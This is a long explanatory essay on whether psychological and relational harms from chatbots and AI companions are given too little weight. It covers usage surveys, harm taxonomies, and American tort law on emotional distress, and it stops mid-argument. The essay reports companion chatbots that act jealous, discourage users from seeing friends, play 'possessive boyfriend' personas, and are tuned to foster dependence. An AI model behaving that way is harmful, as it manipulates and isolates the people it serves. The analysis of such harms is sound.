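# Are psychological harms from conversational AI given too little weight?

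## What it means to underweight a psychological harm

A chatbot is an AI system that people converse with, whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a companion app such as Replika. People mostly use chatbots to look things up and get work done. A sizeable minority also use them for friendship, comfort or advice about their private lives, and some of those users suffer psychological harm or damage to their relationships. Courts, regulators, AI companies and the public then have to decide how much these harms matter compared with physical injury or financial loss. Whether they give them too little weight is hard to settle, partly because people on different sides mean different things by "harm" and "too little".

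A hypothetical woman moves to a new city and begins talking in the evenings to a chatbot that is free and available at any hour. Over the next year she answers fewer messages from friends, then stops making plans, and by the end she speaks to almost nobody outside work. She has no injury and has lost no money. Her situation is plausible. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT, and who is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from fifteen hours a day to eight.

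The invented woman's loss would go uncounted. No doctor has seen her, so no health statistic includes her. Her bank has nothing to refund, and a lawyer would struggle to name the injury. The company that runs the chatbot sees a customer who comes back every day, which most companies treat as good news. Her friends may have noticed, but they don't report such things. None of this proves that the loss is large or that the chatbot caused it. She might have drifted away from people anyway, and the evening conversations might have made a bad year easier to bear.

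### Psychological and relational harm

Psychological harm is a lasting decline in a person's mental state, ranging from serious distress to a diagnosable illness. Relational harm is damage to a person's ties with other people, or to the ability to form them. The woman in the example has suffered relational harm but may not yet have suffered psychological harm.

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, define harm more broadly, as any negative effect on mental or emotional well-being that a chatbot's actions cause. They surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and sorted 290 incidents into 21 kinds of psychological impact, along with 19 chatbot behaviours and 15 personal circumstances that made things worse. One respondent described a chatbot giving potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. Another sent a photograph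 and got unrequested suggestions for changing their appearance. About a third of respondents reported effects that lasted a few days, and 7.6% reported effects that lasted up to a year or more. Counting only lasting harm would exclude much of the first group and keep the second. The study cannot show how common these effects are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience.

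*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed scheme for relational harm. Its 35 categories cover effects on the individual, on a particular relationship and on a person's wider social life. Its most useful rule is that a bad state alone does not count as harm. A user who tells a chatbot about grief for a parent is sad, but the chatbot has not harmed them. By contrast, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping that arose from their relationship with the AI. Nguyen and colleagues use "relational harm" more broadly than the definition above, since anger at a chatbot or dependence on one can qualify even if the user keeps all their human friendships.

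### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of chatbot use vary with the question asked. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. In the same survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

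*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure, classing 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". But the survey counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

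Young people use chatbots for these purposes far more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to this use or resulted from it. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In the United States, nearly two in three teenagers and preteens use chatbots, many of them when stressed, lonely or anxious, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). YouGov (2026) found that 15% of people in Australia had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot.

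Many of these users never went looking for a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support usually arises by accident, as when someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague and ends up venting about them. They cite a national survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such exchanges make up roughly 3% of all conversations on general assistants. Because a count limited to dedicated companion apps would miss most of these people, it makes sense to call a chatbot an AI companion when someone uses it for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker intended.

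### Worse off than what?

Saying that a chatbot harmed someone means that the person would have done better otherwise, but "otherwise" is ambiguous. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) compare the user's actual life with what it would have been without the AI companion, and with what it would have been if the companion's makers had designed it more responsibly. They count a harm if the user is worse off overall than in either case.

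The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the woman would have rated her life 5 out of 10 with no chatbot, rates it 6 with the one she has, and would have rated it 7 with a chatbot that encouraged her to see her friends. She is one point better off than with no chatbot, but one point worse off than with the better design. A company defending its product will use the no-chatbot comparison and a plaintiff will use the better design, though they may agree on every fact about her life.

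Knox and colleagues also say that failing to benefit someone is not a harm, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison to a better design. If the woman is better off than she would have been with nothing, her missing point seems to be a benefit she failed to get. Their own example suggests a way to tell harms from missed benefits. A companion that acts jealous and discourages its user from seeing other people pushes the user towards isolation, whereas a chatbot that never suggests phoning a friend only fails to help. Such discouragement seems uncommon. In the Elon survey, 6% of AI companion users said that their bot at times discourages them from talking with others.

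The better-design baseline also needs a limit, because anyone can imagine a better product. Knox and colleagues ask for realistic alternatives, which is most sensibly read as designs the company could have built at the time. Which baseline to use depends on the decision being made. A legislator considering a ban on companion apps for children needs to know how children would fare without them. A regulator writing a design rule, or a court judging whether a company was careless, needs the comparison with a better design. A car with bad brakes may leave its owner better off than having no car, but that does not excuse the bad brakes.

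### Risk factors and harms

Companies and researchers mostly work from transcripts, where worrying behaviour is much easier to find than harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. These include claiming to have emotions, asking users to stay because the chatbot needs them, offering itself as a substitute for human company, and promising to take the user's side regardless of the evidence. The team, all at Microsoft, call these behaviours risk factors and warn against treating any single detection as proof that somebody suffered. Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether an affectionate sentence left a user unmoved or drew them further away from other people.

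Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings were justified. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Quoting the overreliance figure as a rate of harm would therefore overstate the harm they observed by a factor of six.

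The lower figure is not a reliable rate of harm either. Most of the 117 instances of harm that the annotators marked were bad feelings during the chat or dependence on the AI. Only two, one labelled displacement and the other divorce, clearly concern the user's ties to other people. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median chat history covered about a tenth of a day. That is too short to show someone slowly withdrawing from other people over a year, and the transcripts don't record whether a user's friends have stopped calling.

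Researchers can get closer to observing harm by asking the same people twice. In a study run in collaboration with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. People assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed. This looks like the beginning of the invented woman's story, but it is still a risk factor, because a change in stated preference after one month is not the loss of a friendship.

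### What "underweighted" means

An institution can give a harm too little weight in three ways, and proof of one is not proof of the others. It can fail to count the harm, as when a woman's isolation appears in nobody's records. It can count the harm but treat it as less serious than it is, as a court would if it awarded less for a year of despair than for a year of back pain that was no worse. Or it can give the harm less research, staff or lawmaking time than other problems of the same size.

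One workable standard is that a harm gets too little weight when it gets less than its effect on well-being warrants, after allowing for uncertain proof. Economists have several units for measuring that effect. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or the equivalent in a longer time in worse health. A disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) for how much health a condition takes away. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. The choice matters a good deal for relational harm, because a person can lose every friend without having any illness that a clinician would record.

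A simple way to allow for uncertain proof is to give a harm a weight of p × L, where L is the units of well-being the person loses and p is the probability that the chatbot caused the loss. Suppose a delivery van knocks down a cyclist, who loses one WELLBY, and the cause is certain. The isolated woman also loses one WELLBY, but the evidence supports only a 40% chance that the chatbot caused her loss. A regulator who gave her case 40% of the weight of the cyclist's would be following the evidence. One who gave it 5% would be applying a discount, which means giving psychological or relational harm less weight than a physical harm that lowers well-being equally. An institution can also count the same doubt twice, by demanding stricter proof before it will look at a case and then paying less because the case seems doubtful.

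A harm is systematically underweighted when different institutions err in the same direction, by giving it too little weight. If courts awarded too little compensation for distress while legislators spent more time on chatbots than the harm deserved, society would be handling the harm badly but not systematically underweighting it.

Attention is the hardest of the three to judge. Chandra and colleagues argue that earlier lists of AI risks under-represent psychological risk by treating it as a sub-category. That criticism is fair, but a risk's place in a taxonomy is weak evidence of how much money and staff it receives. The public is at least somewhat concerned. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. For loneliness, 39% said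 they hurt and 19% said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Yet when Gottfried and colleagues asked about people's own happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. The polls cannot show whether this difference arises because the harm falls on a minority, because people worry about others more than the facts warrant, or because users are poor judges of slow changes in themselves.

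Suicides are hard to classify as either psychological or physical harm. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from life offline. Adam Raine died at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family testified about them to the US Senate. How far the chatbots contributed is a separate question. Any contribution came through the boys' minds and relationships, but the official record shows a death with a bodily cause. If such deaths are classified as psychological harm, the hearings and lawsuits can be cited as proof that institutions take psychological harm seriously. If they are classified as physical harm, the same response can be used to argue that institutions act only after someone dies. Knox and colleagues list human death separately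 from reduced emotional well-being, which is the better approach. The months of distress before a death then count as psychological harm in their own right, and a strong reaction to the death isn't treated as evidence that the distress was given enough weight.

There are three positions on the main question. The first is that institutions systematically give psychological and relational harms from chatbots less weight than their effect on people's lives warrants, even after fairly allowing for doubt. The second is that these harms do get less weight, but that this is justified because distress is harder to verify, trace to a single cause and value in money than a fracture or a theft. The third is that chatbot harms already get too much attention, because a few terrible cases have caused more alarm than the evidence about ordinary users supports.

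## The case that law gives psychological harm too little weight

People who think law gives psychological harm too little weight usually start with American tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Drivers, for example, ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but there is ordinarily no such duty to avoid causing distress alone, unless the case fits an exception. In *The Future of Emotional Harm*, Grey (2015) asks why the law should still give distress claims this second-class standing now that scientists know much more about what distress does to the brain.

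### How American courts treat distress

Courts do award money for distress, often readily. A cyclist who breaks a leg can claim for pain, fear and lost sleep as well as for the hospital bill. Lawyers call damages for this kind of distress "parasitic" because they depend on another injury. Courts also compensate distress that comes with some long-established wrongs, such as assault, false imprisonment and defamation.

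A person with no other injury can sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The plaintiff must show that the defendant deliberately or recklessly caused severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. If the conduct is bad enough, courts largely presume that the distress followed, and the plaintiff generally needs no medical witness.

The remaining claims are stand-alone claims over carelessness, meaning lawsuits for emotional distress that someone carelessly caused without a bodily injury or another legal wrong. Most complaints about chatbots would fall here, since companies rarely intend to distress their customers. Courts are far more suspicious of these claims than of claims about deliberate cruelty. Distress is no easier to fake when the defendant was careless, although cruelty is at least some evidence of distress because it would upset almost anyone. Courts began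 with a rule of no liability and then allowed a few cases at a time through limited-duty rules, which are legal tests that can stop a distress claim before a jury weighs its evidence.

### The limited-duty rules

The oldest of these tests is physical impact. Chamallas and Kerber (1990), in *Women, Mothers, and the Law of Fright*, describe how nineteenth-century courts refused to compensate fright, however severe its effects, unless something had also struck the plaintiff. Judges who disliked the results stretched the test to include a minor burn or dust in the eye. In 1902 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, defended the impact rule as a practical way to tell real claims from false ones, but dust in the eye is very weak evidence that someone's terror was real. Georgia and Indiana still required an impact when Grey surveyed the field.

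Other courts replaced the impact requirement with a zone-of-danger test, under which the plaintiff must have been at risk of bodily harm. Passengers on an airliner that plunges and recovers can claim for their terror even if they land unhurt, but workers who have breathed asbestos and spend years dreading cancer usually cannot. The US Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), partly because early payouts for fear might leave less money for people who later fell ill.

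The bystander rule governs claims by people who feared for somebody else. Many courts once rejected these claims unless the plaintiff was also in danger. California's Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), which Margery Dillon brought after seeing a careless driver kill her daughter. Courts that follow *Dillon* generally look for a plaintiff who had a close relationship with the victim and saw the accident happen.

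Some states require people suing for emotional distress to show that it caused physical symptoms, such as an ulcer or a heart attack. California abandoned this requirement in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). The court pointed out that the rule allowed claims for mild distress with a physical symptom but barred claims for grave distress without one.

The newest tests concern the severity of the distress. Many courts require serious emotional harm, meaning that the plaintiff suffered badly and that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have too. A minority of states go further and require a disorder that a professional could diagnose. States have kept, dropped and combined these tests in different ways, so a claim can succeed in one state and fail in another on the same facts.

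### Sections 45 to 48 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, tries to organize such case law by publishing Restatements, which courts may follow or ignore. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts covers emotional harm in four sections, published in 2012.

Section 45 sets emotional harm apart from bodily harm. According to the official comment, doctors can usually verify a bodily injury objectively, but evidence of the existence and severity of emotional harm ordinarily comes from what the sufferer reports. Section 46 covers intentional or reckless infliction of emotional harm. Section 48 covers bystanders, who must witness a sudden, serious bodily injury to a close family member as it happens in order to recover.

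Section 47 matters most for chatbots. It allows a claim for serious emotional harm caused by negligence in two situations. Section 47(a) applies when the defendant put the plaintiff in danger of immediate bodily harm and the distress came from that danger. Section 47(b) applies when the negligence occurred in certain activities, undertakings or relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The traditional examples are a funeral home that mishandles a body and a telegram that wrongly announces a death. Courts have since added a clinic that wrongly told a patient he had HIV and a lawyer who mishandled an immigration case.

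The same Restatement takes the opposite starting point for physical harm. Under Section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and courts should make exceptions only in unusual classes of case. So when a plaintiff is physically injured, the defendant has to argue against a duty of care, whereas a distressed plaintiff has to argue for one. This difference is probably the clearest evidence for the claim that American law ranks the two harms, because it applies before a court considers how badly a particular person suffered.

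English courts require a "recognised psychiatric illness", which excludes ordinary grief and anxiety however painful. Canada used the same test until its Supreme Court dropped it in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017). A Canadian claimant must now show a serious and prolonged disturbance, and can do so through the testimony of friends and family. The Restatement describes its own test, "serious emotional harm", as only modestly different from the English one, but that difference could decide the case of someone with months of severe distress and no diagnosis.

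### Ware v. ANW

In October 2002, Daniel Ware, aged four, fell asleep on the bus to his preschool in Kansas. The driver parked in the school district's lot and left without noticing him. Daniel woke, climbed out and started walking to the downtown pharmacy where his mother worked. A relative spotted him in a McDonald's car park. For months afterwards he was afraid of going to school. The following March, he vomited at school when he heard that his class would take a bus trip the next day, and he vomited again at home while begging his mother not to make him go. Three months later he was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

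His parents sued the preschool, which asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. Grey recounts that the preschool did not dispute the diagnosis or its cause. Its lawyer was willing to concede, for the purposes of that request, that "this kid did sustain a real mental injury". The preschool argued instead that Kansas law did not compensate this kind of injury. The trial judge agreed, and in 2008 the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld the ruling, holding that vomiting was neither a physical injury nor a physical impact.

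The appeal court defended the physical-injury requirement as a guard against "feigned or counterfeit" distress, adding that distress is common and usually trivial. Neither reason applies to Daniel's case. The preschool's concession put the probability p in the earlier p × L weighting at or near 1, and nobody argued that the loss L was zero, yet the claim received no weight. A discount for weak evidence can't explain that result, because the preschool had accepted the evidence.

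*Ware* shows that the rule can exclude an injury that nobody disputes, but not how often that happens or how many false claims the rule keeps out. The preschool could have contested the diagnosis at a trial, and any clear-cut rule will sometimes give the wrong result. Grey says that the outcome is typical of these claims, but supports this with a survey of legal doctrine, not a count of how many genuine claims fail.

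### A chatbot user under the same rules

Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who gave up her friends for a chatbot, gets worse. She stops sleeping and has panic attacks, and a psychiatrist diagnoses major depression. Her transcripts show the chatbot discouraging her from seeing other people. She has not hurt herself. She sues the company in an American court.

She has no bodily injury, so she can't claim distress damages as part of an injury claim. To prove intentional infliction of emotional distress, she would have to show that the company's conduct was outrageous, and designing a product to keep people talking is ordinary business practice. Her chances would improve if internal documents showed that the company knew its product was making users ill and carried on. Otherwise she is left with a negligence claim. The table compares her position with Daniel's under each test.

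| Test | Daniel Ware | The chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | Fails | Fails: she only read and typed |
| Zone of danger | Arguable: he walked through a town alone | Fails: she faced no immediate bodily danger |
| Bystander rule | Does not apply | Does not apply to her; a parent who watched her decline would fail, because there was no sudden bodily injury |
| Physical symptoms | Fails: vomiting was not enough in Kansas | Doubtful: sleeplessness might be enough in some states |
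| Serious harm | Probably passes | Passes only if a reasonable person would also have suffered badly |
| Diagnosable disorder | Passes | Passes |
| Special relationship, section 47(b) | Arguable: a preschool had charge of a small child | Open |

Her best argument rests on section 47(b). According to the Restatement's comment, the relationships the section covers typically make serious emotional harm likely, or give one side power over the other. A company that sells a devoted partner is selling an emotional relationship, and it can alter that partner whenever it likes, which gives it more power over its users than a funeral home has over the people it serves. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* reports that some users felt a deep loss when Replika removed its companions' sexual behaviour in February 2023.

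The argument is weaker against the maker of a general assistant, which could say that it never undertook to look after its users' feelings. A judge might also hesitate because many other people could sue, since chatbots have millions of users and most people have been miserable at some point. The wording of section 47(b) does not settle the matter. The lawsuits decided so far come up later.

The woman lost her friends before she became depressed, and the loss did not especially distress her. She could not have met any of these tests then, because they all require emotional harm. Tort law does compensate some relational losses. A husband or wife can often sue for loss of consortium, the loss of an injured spouse's company and help, but there is no equivalent claim for friends who drifted away. The law therefore gives relational harm even less weight than psychological harm, however well it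 is proved.

### How courts decided which harms were emotional

Chamallas and Kerber argue that judges drew the legal boundary between physical and emotional harm rather than following a natural one, and that the plaintiff's sex affected where they drew it.

Their first example is *Lynch v. Knight*, an English case of 1861. Jane Knight alleged that the defendant had falsely accused her of immorality and that her husband had thrown her out as a result. She lost, and the case became famous for a remark by Lord Wensleydale: "Mental pain or anxiety the law cannot value, and does not pretend to redress". He also explained why a husband could sue for the loss of his spouse's company but a wife could not. He reasoned that a wife's help in the house had a price because it resembled the work of a hired servant, while a husband gave his wife only her keep and his affection, and the affection had no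 price. Lawyers now treat the two losses as the same injury, but in 1861 the husband's was considered material and the wife's emotional.

In a typical fright case, a careless driver narrowly missed a pregnant woman, and the shock caused a miscarriage. Most people would call that a physical injury. Courts classed it with emotional harm because fright caused it, then rejected the claim because the car hadn't hit her. The rules didn't mention sex, but women brought such claims far more often than men.

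This history seriously weakens the idea that the categories are simply given. It is weaker evidence that the rules are wrong today, because a rule with ugly origins can still be justified. The point about sex also doesn't apply neatly to AI companions, because about 60% of their users are men, according to an estimate Huntington cites.

Chamallas's *Unpacking Emotional Distress* offers a version of the argument that carries over better. It holds that the law ranks physical injury above emotional and relational harm, which puts a whole type of claim at a disadvantage, including when a man brings it. Two cases show how much then depends on whether judges take a relationship seriously. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a man had secretly filmed himself and the plaintiff having sex and shown the tape to others. A jury found for her, but the Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict because it found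 no independent duty to support a negligence claim, and a sexual relationship did not create one. In *Corgan v. Muehling* (1991), a therapist had sex with his patient under the guise of treatment. One judge dissented, objecting that nobody had alleged that the parties "fell off a bed", but the Illinois Supreme Court let her negligence claim proceed without any physical symptoms because a therapist owes a patient a duty of care.

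The chatbot user falls between these two plaintiffs. Like the patient, she has a contract with the defendant, but the company may have promised her no more than a pleasant conversation. Chamallas thinks courts should ask which of the plaintiff's interests the defendant's conduct endangered, rather than look to the contract, and should protect the most important interests even against carelessness. Chamallas gives priority to sexual autonomy, reproduction and close family ties, so this approach would help the chatbot user only if a court added her friendships or her peace of mind to that list.

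Chamallas sees section 47(b) as real progress because it changes the question from whether courts should compensate negligently caused distress to when they should. When the Restatement's drafters decided in 2001 to take emotional harm out of the general principles of tort law, Chamallas (2001) had objected in *Removing Emotional Harm from the Core of Tort Law* that lawyers and judges most need guidance where the law is contested.

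### Juries and brain scans

Grey makes the most practical proposal, which is that judges should stop using limited-duty rules to decide whether distress is real and treat that as a question of evidence like any other. The judge would decide whether expert testimony was reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury would decide whether to believe it. If the jury got it wrong, the judge could still reduce an excessive award or order a new trial. People with trivial distress would receive only small damages, as people with trivial bruises do now.

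In support of this, Grey points out that juries already judge feelings they cannot see. They put a figure on pain and suffering whenever a plaintiff has a bodily injury, even a small one, and they hear claims for whiplash, which is about as easy to fake as anxiety. If jurors can assess the suffering of a driver with a sore neck, it is hard to see why they could not assess Daniel Ware's.

Grey also claims, more ambitiously, that neuroscience is close to letting courts verify distress objectively. The evidence comes mostly from research on PTSD. In a 2004 study of Vietnam veterans, those with PTSD had an overactive amygdala, a region involved in fear, and an underactive medial prefrontal cortex, which helps control emotion. Their symptoms were worse when activity in these regions was further from normal. A 2007 analysis of pooled brain-scan studies found heightened amygdala activity in all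 three anxiety disorders it covered, with wider disturbances in PTSD.

These are averages over groups, but a court has to decide about one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan pattern appears in 80% of people with PTSD and 20% of people without it. Among 100 claimants, half of whom have PTSD, the scan would correctly identify 40, miss 10, and wrongly flag 10 who don't have it. That is useful evidence, but much less conclusive than an X-ray of a broken arm.

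Even an accurate brain scan might not show what harm the defendant caused. In one study of twins, veterans with PTSD had less grey matter in part of the brain than their twins who had not been through trauma, which suggests that the disorder or the trauma caused the loss. In another, both the veterans with PTSD and their healthy twins had raised activity in a neighbouring region, which looks like a vulnerability that the veterans had before the trauma. Plaintiffs seldom have a scan from before the injury, or an identical twin who avoided the trauma, for comparison.

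Grey concedes most of this in a footnote, writing that a brain scan alone cannot establish whether an individual has suffered emotional harm. Researchers check the scans against interviews and questionnaires, so the weaknesses of those methods carry over to the scans. The evidence Grey gives therefore does not support the claim that science can verify distress in an individual.

The research also fits chatbot users poorly. A PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death or serious injury, and a year of engrossing conversations with a chatbot doesn't meet that requirement. Studies of combat veterans would do little to support a claim by a depressed or isolated user.

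Grey's proposal about juries doesn't depend on the scans. Daniel had a diagnosis, relatives who had watched him change and an opponent who conceded the point. Relying on neuroscience might even backfire. If judges came to expect a scan, they would be reviving the physical-symptoms test in a new form, and people whose suffering left no visible trace would be excluded again.

Grey admits that removing the limited-duty rules would let more claims through. Courts could keep some limits to stop liability from growing without end, provided they defended them on that ground and stopped presenting them as tests of whether a claim is honest. Defenders of the present rules tend to worry more about the number of claims than about fraud, and Grey's argument mostly doesn't address that worry.

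### Extending the case to AI companions

Huntington complains that legal scholars who study AI concentrate on physical and economic harm and overlook what AI does to relationships. The American Law Institute may be doing the same. In October 2024 it announced a project on civil liability for AI that, according to Huntington, covers only physical harm. This repeats the order the Restatement's drafters followed a generation earlier, although starting with the easier cases does not mean dismissing the harder ones.

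Huntington's remedy is to borrow from family law. Courts and legislatures constantly intervene in relationships, even though people often call them private, on the grounds that good relationships sustain people and bad ones can ruin them. Protection against domestic violence once covered only spouses and now extends to couples who live together or date. Much of the reasoning concerns attachment, the human drive to form close bonds. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, infant monkeys clung for hours a day to a cloth-covered dummy, even when a bare wire one supplied their milk. A creature can become deeply attached to something that does not reciprocate. Attachment also makes a person easy to hurt, which is why an insult from a partner is worse than one from a stranger.

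Users of Character.AI could pick a "possessive boyfriend", one of many personas that other users had made. Such companions express jealousy, ask where the user is and try to limit contact with other people. Domestic violence experts treat all of these as warning signs in a man. Someone who thinks psychological harms get too little weight can fairly ask why the same behaviour should count for nothing from a product. One answer is that the user chose the companion and can delete it. Huntington would say that attachment makes leaving harder than it looks, and that the company holds most of the power.

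The analogy has limits, several of which Huntington acknowledges. The case for regulation is often conditional, holding that the state has an interest in acting if research shows that AI companions increase loneliness. Family law has itself done harm, particularly to poor and minority families who lost children to foster care. Huntington replies that rules for AI companions would constrain companies and not families, though they would also restrict what adults may choose for themselves. Family law also protects spouses, partners, parents and children, but mostly leaves out friendship. The woman who lost her friends would therefore find little in it about those friendships, even if it offered a way of thinking about the relationship that replaced them.

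In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero prefers product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. A companion built to maximise engagement and foster dependence could have a defective design, and a company that knew its product harmed vulnerable users could be liable for failing to warn them. This approach fits the earlier comparison with a better design, because a plaintiff need not show that she would have been better off without any chatbot. Unlike with family law, courts could start at once, case by case. But a plaintiff who proves a defect must still have suffered a kind of harm for which courts award damages. If her harm is purely emotional, the limited-duty rules are likely to apply again, so product liability would help most where distress has already led to a physical injury.

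How judges classify a chatbot could therefore matter as much as what it did. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, a July 2026 survey of scholarship, lists consumer product, online platform, medical tool and relationship-like technology among the possible classifications. It also describes law professor Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers and hold them accountable much as malpractice law holds doctors accountable. If courts accepted that approach, a chatbot user's legal position would be more like that of the patient in *Corgan*, to whom a professional owed a duty of care.

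In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, an article in press, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) doubt that existing legal categories can adequately cover harm from companion AI. They accept that most conversations with AI companions do no harm and that many people benefit. But they argue that when harm does occur, it develops over a long series of exchanges, and that the law is poorly suited to harm that develops this way. They call for a theory of harm specific to companion AI.

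The limited-duty rules support this argument. Impact, near miss and sudden injury to a relative all happen on a particular date, but lawyers would struggle to name the day on which the woman in the example was injured. Teo and colleagues also describe emergent vulnerability, a weakness that arises during the interaction and that nobody could have fully specified in advance. Laws usually protect groups whose vulnerability is already known, such as children, and someone who was robust when she downloaded the app belongs to no such group.

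Emergent vulnerability also makes it harder to apply the requirement that a reasonable person would have suffered badly. If the court imagines a reasonable person reading the chatbot's messages for the first time, almost any of them will seem harmless. But a message discouraging her from seeing a friend may look much more serious if the court imagines a reasonable person who has talked to the chatbot every night for a year. Taking that history into account is fairer to the user, but it requires the court to decide how far the company was responsible for her state by then.

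## The case that a lower legal weight is justified

The most careful defenders of the present rules accept that distress can ruin a life as much as a bodily injury can. They still think courts should give it less weight, either because people are partly responsible for their own emotions or because courts handle distress badly.

### A duty to look after one's own emotions

In *Emotional Duties*, Goldberg (2015) proposes a new reason for ranking bodily harm above emotional harm, which is that people have a duty to take reasonable care of their own emotional health. Goldberg acknowledges that neuroscientists, social scientists and feminist scholars have undermined the older reasons. In a later article on free speech, Goldberg (2016) applies the same idea to harm that words cause.

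The argument starts from the premise that an insult, unlike a blow, hurts only through the listener's values, mood and reading of the situation. The same words can devastate one person and amuse another, so a speaker often can't foresee their effect. Adults can also generally resist emotional manipulation that comes from words alone, "absent extraordinary influences". Because they can, Goldberg holds them responsible for doing so, and concludes that other people owe them less protection from distress than from physical injury.

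Goldberg adds that a broad duty to protect other people's feelings would limit everyone's freedom. People could risk being sued for criticising an employee or ending a friendship. The law can still protect specific interests whose loss is upsetting. For example, someone locked in a room mainly suffers fear and anger, but in a false imprisonment claim the courts compensate them for the loss of liberty.

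This argument doesn't depend on whether distress is genuine, so better brain scans would not refute it. It also has some force in the case of the woman who drifted away from her friends. She could have noticed how she was spending her evenings and called someone. People manage similar temptations with television and work, and nobody expects a broadcaster to check whether its viewers still have friends.

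But people also have a duty to look after their own bodies. If a driver hits a cyclist who was riding at night without lights, a jury in most American states would reduce the cyclist's damages by her share of the blame, at least if the driver was more at fault. Likewise, a jury that found the isolated woman 30% responsible would cut an award of $100,000 to $70,000. If the company owed her no duty, she would get nothing, however careful she had been. Goldberg could answer that letting juries examine how well people manage their feelings would be intrusive. Still, the duty of self-care is a much better reason to reduce careless plaintiffs' damages than to deny damages to every plaintiff.

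### Children, people in crisis and products built for attachment

Goldberg's argument about autonomy concerns adults, so it gives no reason to refuse a claim like that of Daniel Ware, who was four. A teenager can reasonably bear a little of the duty, and parents some more, but that would not excuse a company that sold a romantic companion to a 14-year-old.

An adult in crisis may have temporarily lost the capacity that the duty requires. A stranger who says something hurtful usually can't know that, but a chatbot's operator has evidence of it when the user has typed that she hasn't slept for four days and sees no point in going on. The woman in the example had the most control in the first weeks, when nothing seemed wrong, and the least by the time the warning signs were obvious. Holding her to the duty throughout would mean blaming her for failing to act on information she didn't yet have.

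A companion that says it loves its user, remembers everything they confide and objects when they log off is a good candidate for an "extraordinary influence". If a company tuned those behaviours to keep people talking, it would be weakening the self-control that it later accused the plaintiff of not using. Goldberg also points out that harm from speech often depends on context and passes through many other people. Those reasons fit private chats poorly, because a companion talks to one person and its operator may hold months of context. The argument works better for a general assistant that answered a lonely person's questions politely and did nothing to keep them talking.

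### A practical line for judges

Several scholars accuse tort law of mind-body dualism, roughly the belief that mind and body are separate and that the body is more real. Petrov rejects the charge in *The Physical-Emotional Distinction in Tort*. Judges have acknowledged for decades that mind and body are connected, and Ohio's Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that emotional injury can be as severe and debilitating as physical harm. Petrov thinks judges use the distinction between physical and emotional harm as a heuristic to make a hard decision manageable.

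It is hard to decide which setbacks deserve a trial. Petrov imagines a parent suing a child for not studying law or medicine, and a jazz saxophonist suing an undisciplined drummer. Courts need a way to refuse such cases, but tests based on "serious" harm or "autonomy" only replace one vague term with another. By contrast, nearly everybody understands the difference between a hurt arm and hurt self-esteem. This distinction may also come naturally, since two research teams found that children learn to see physical harm as wrong before emotional harm.

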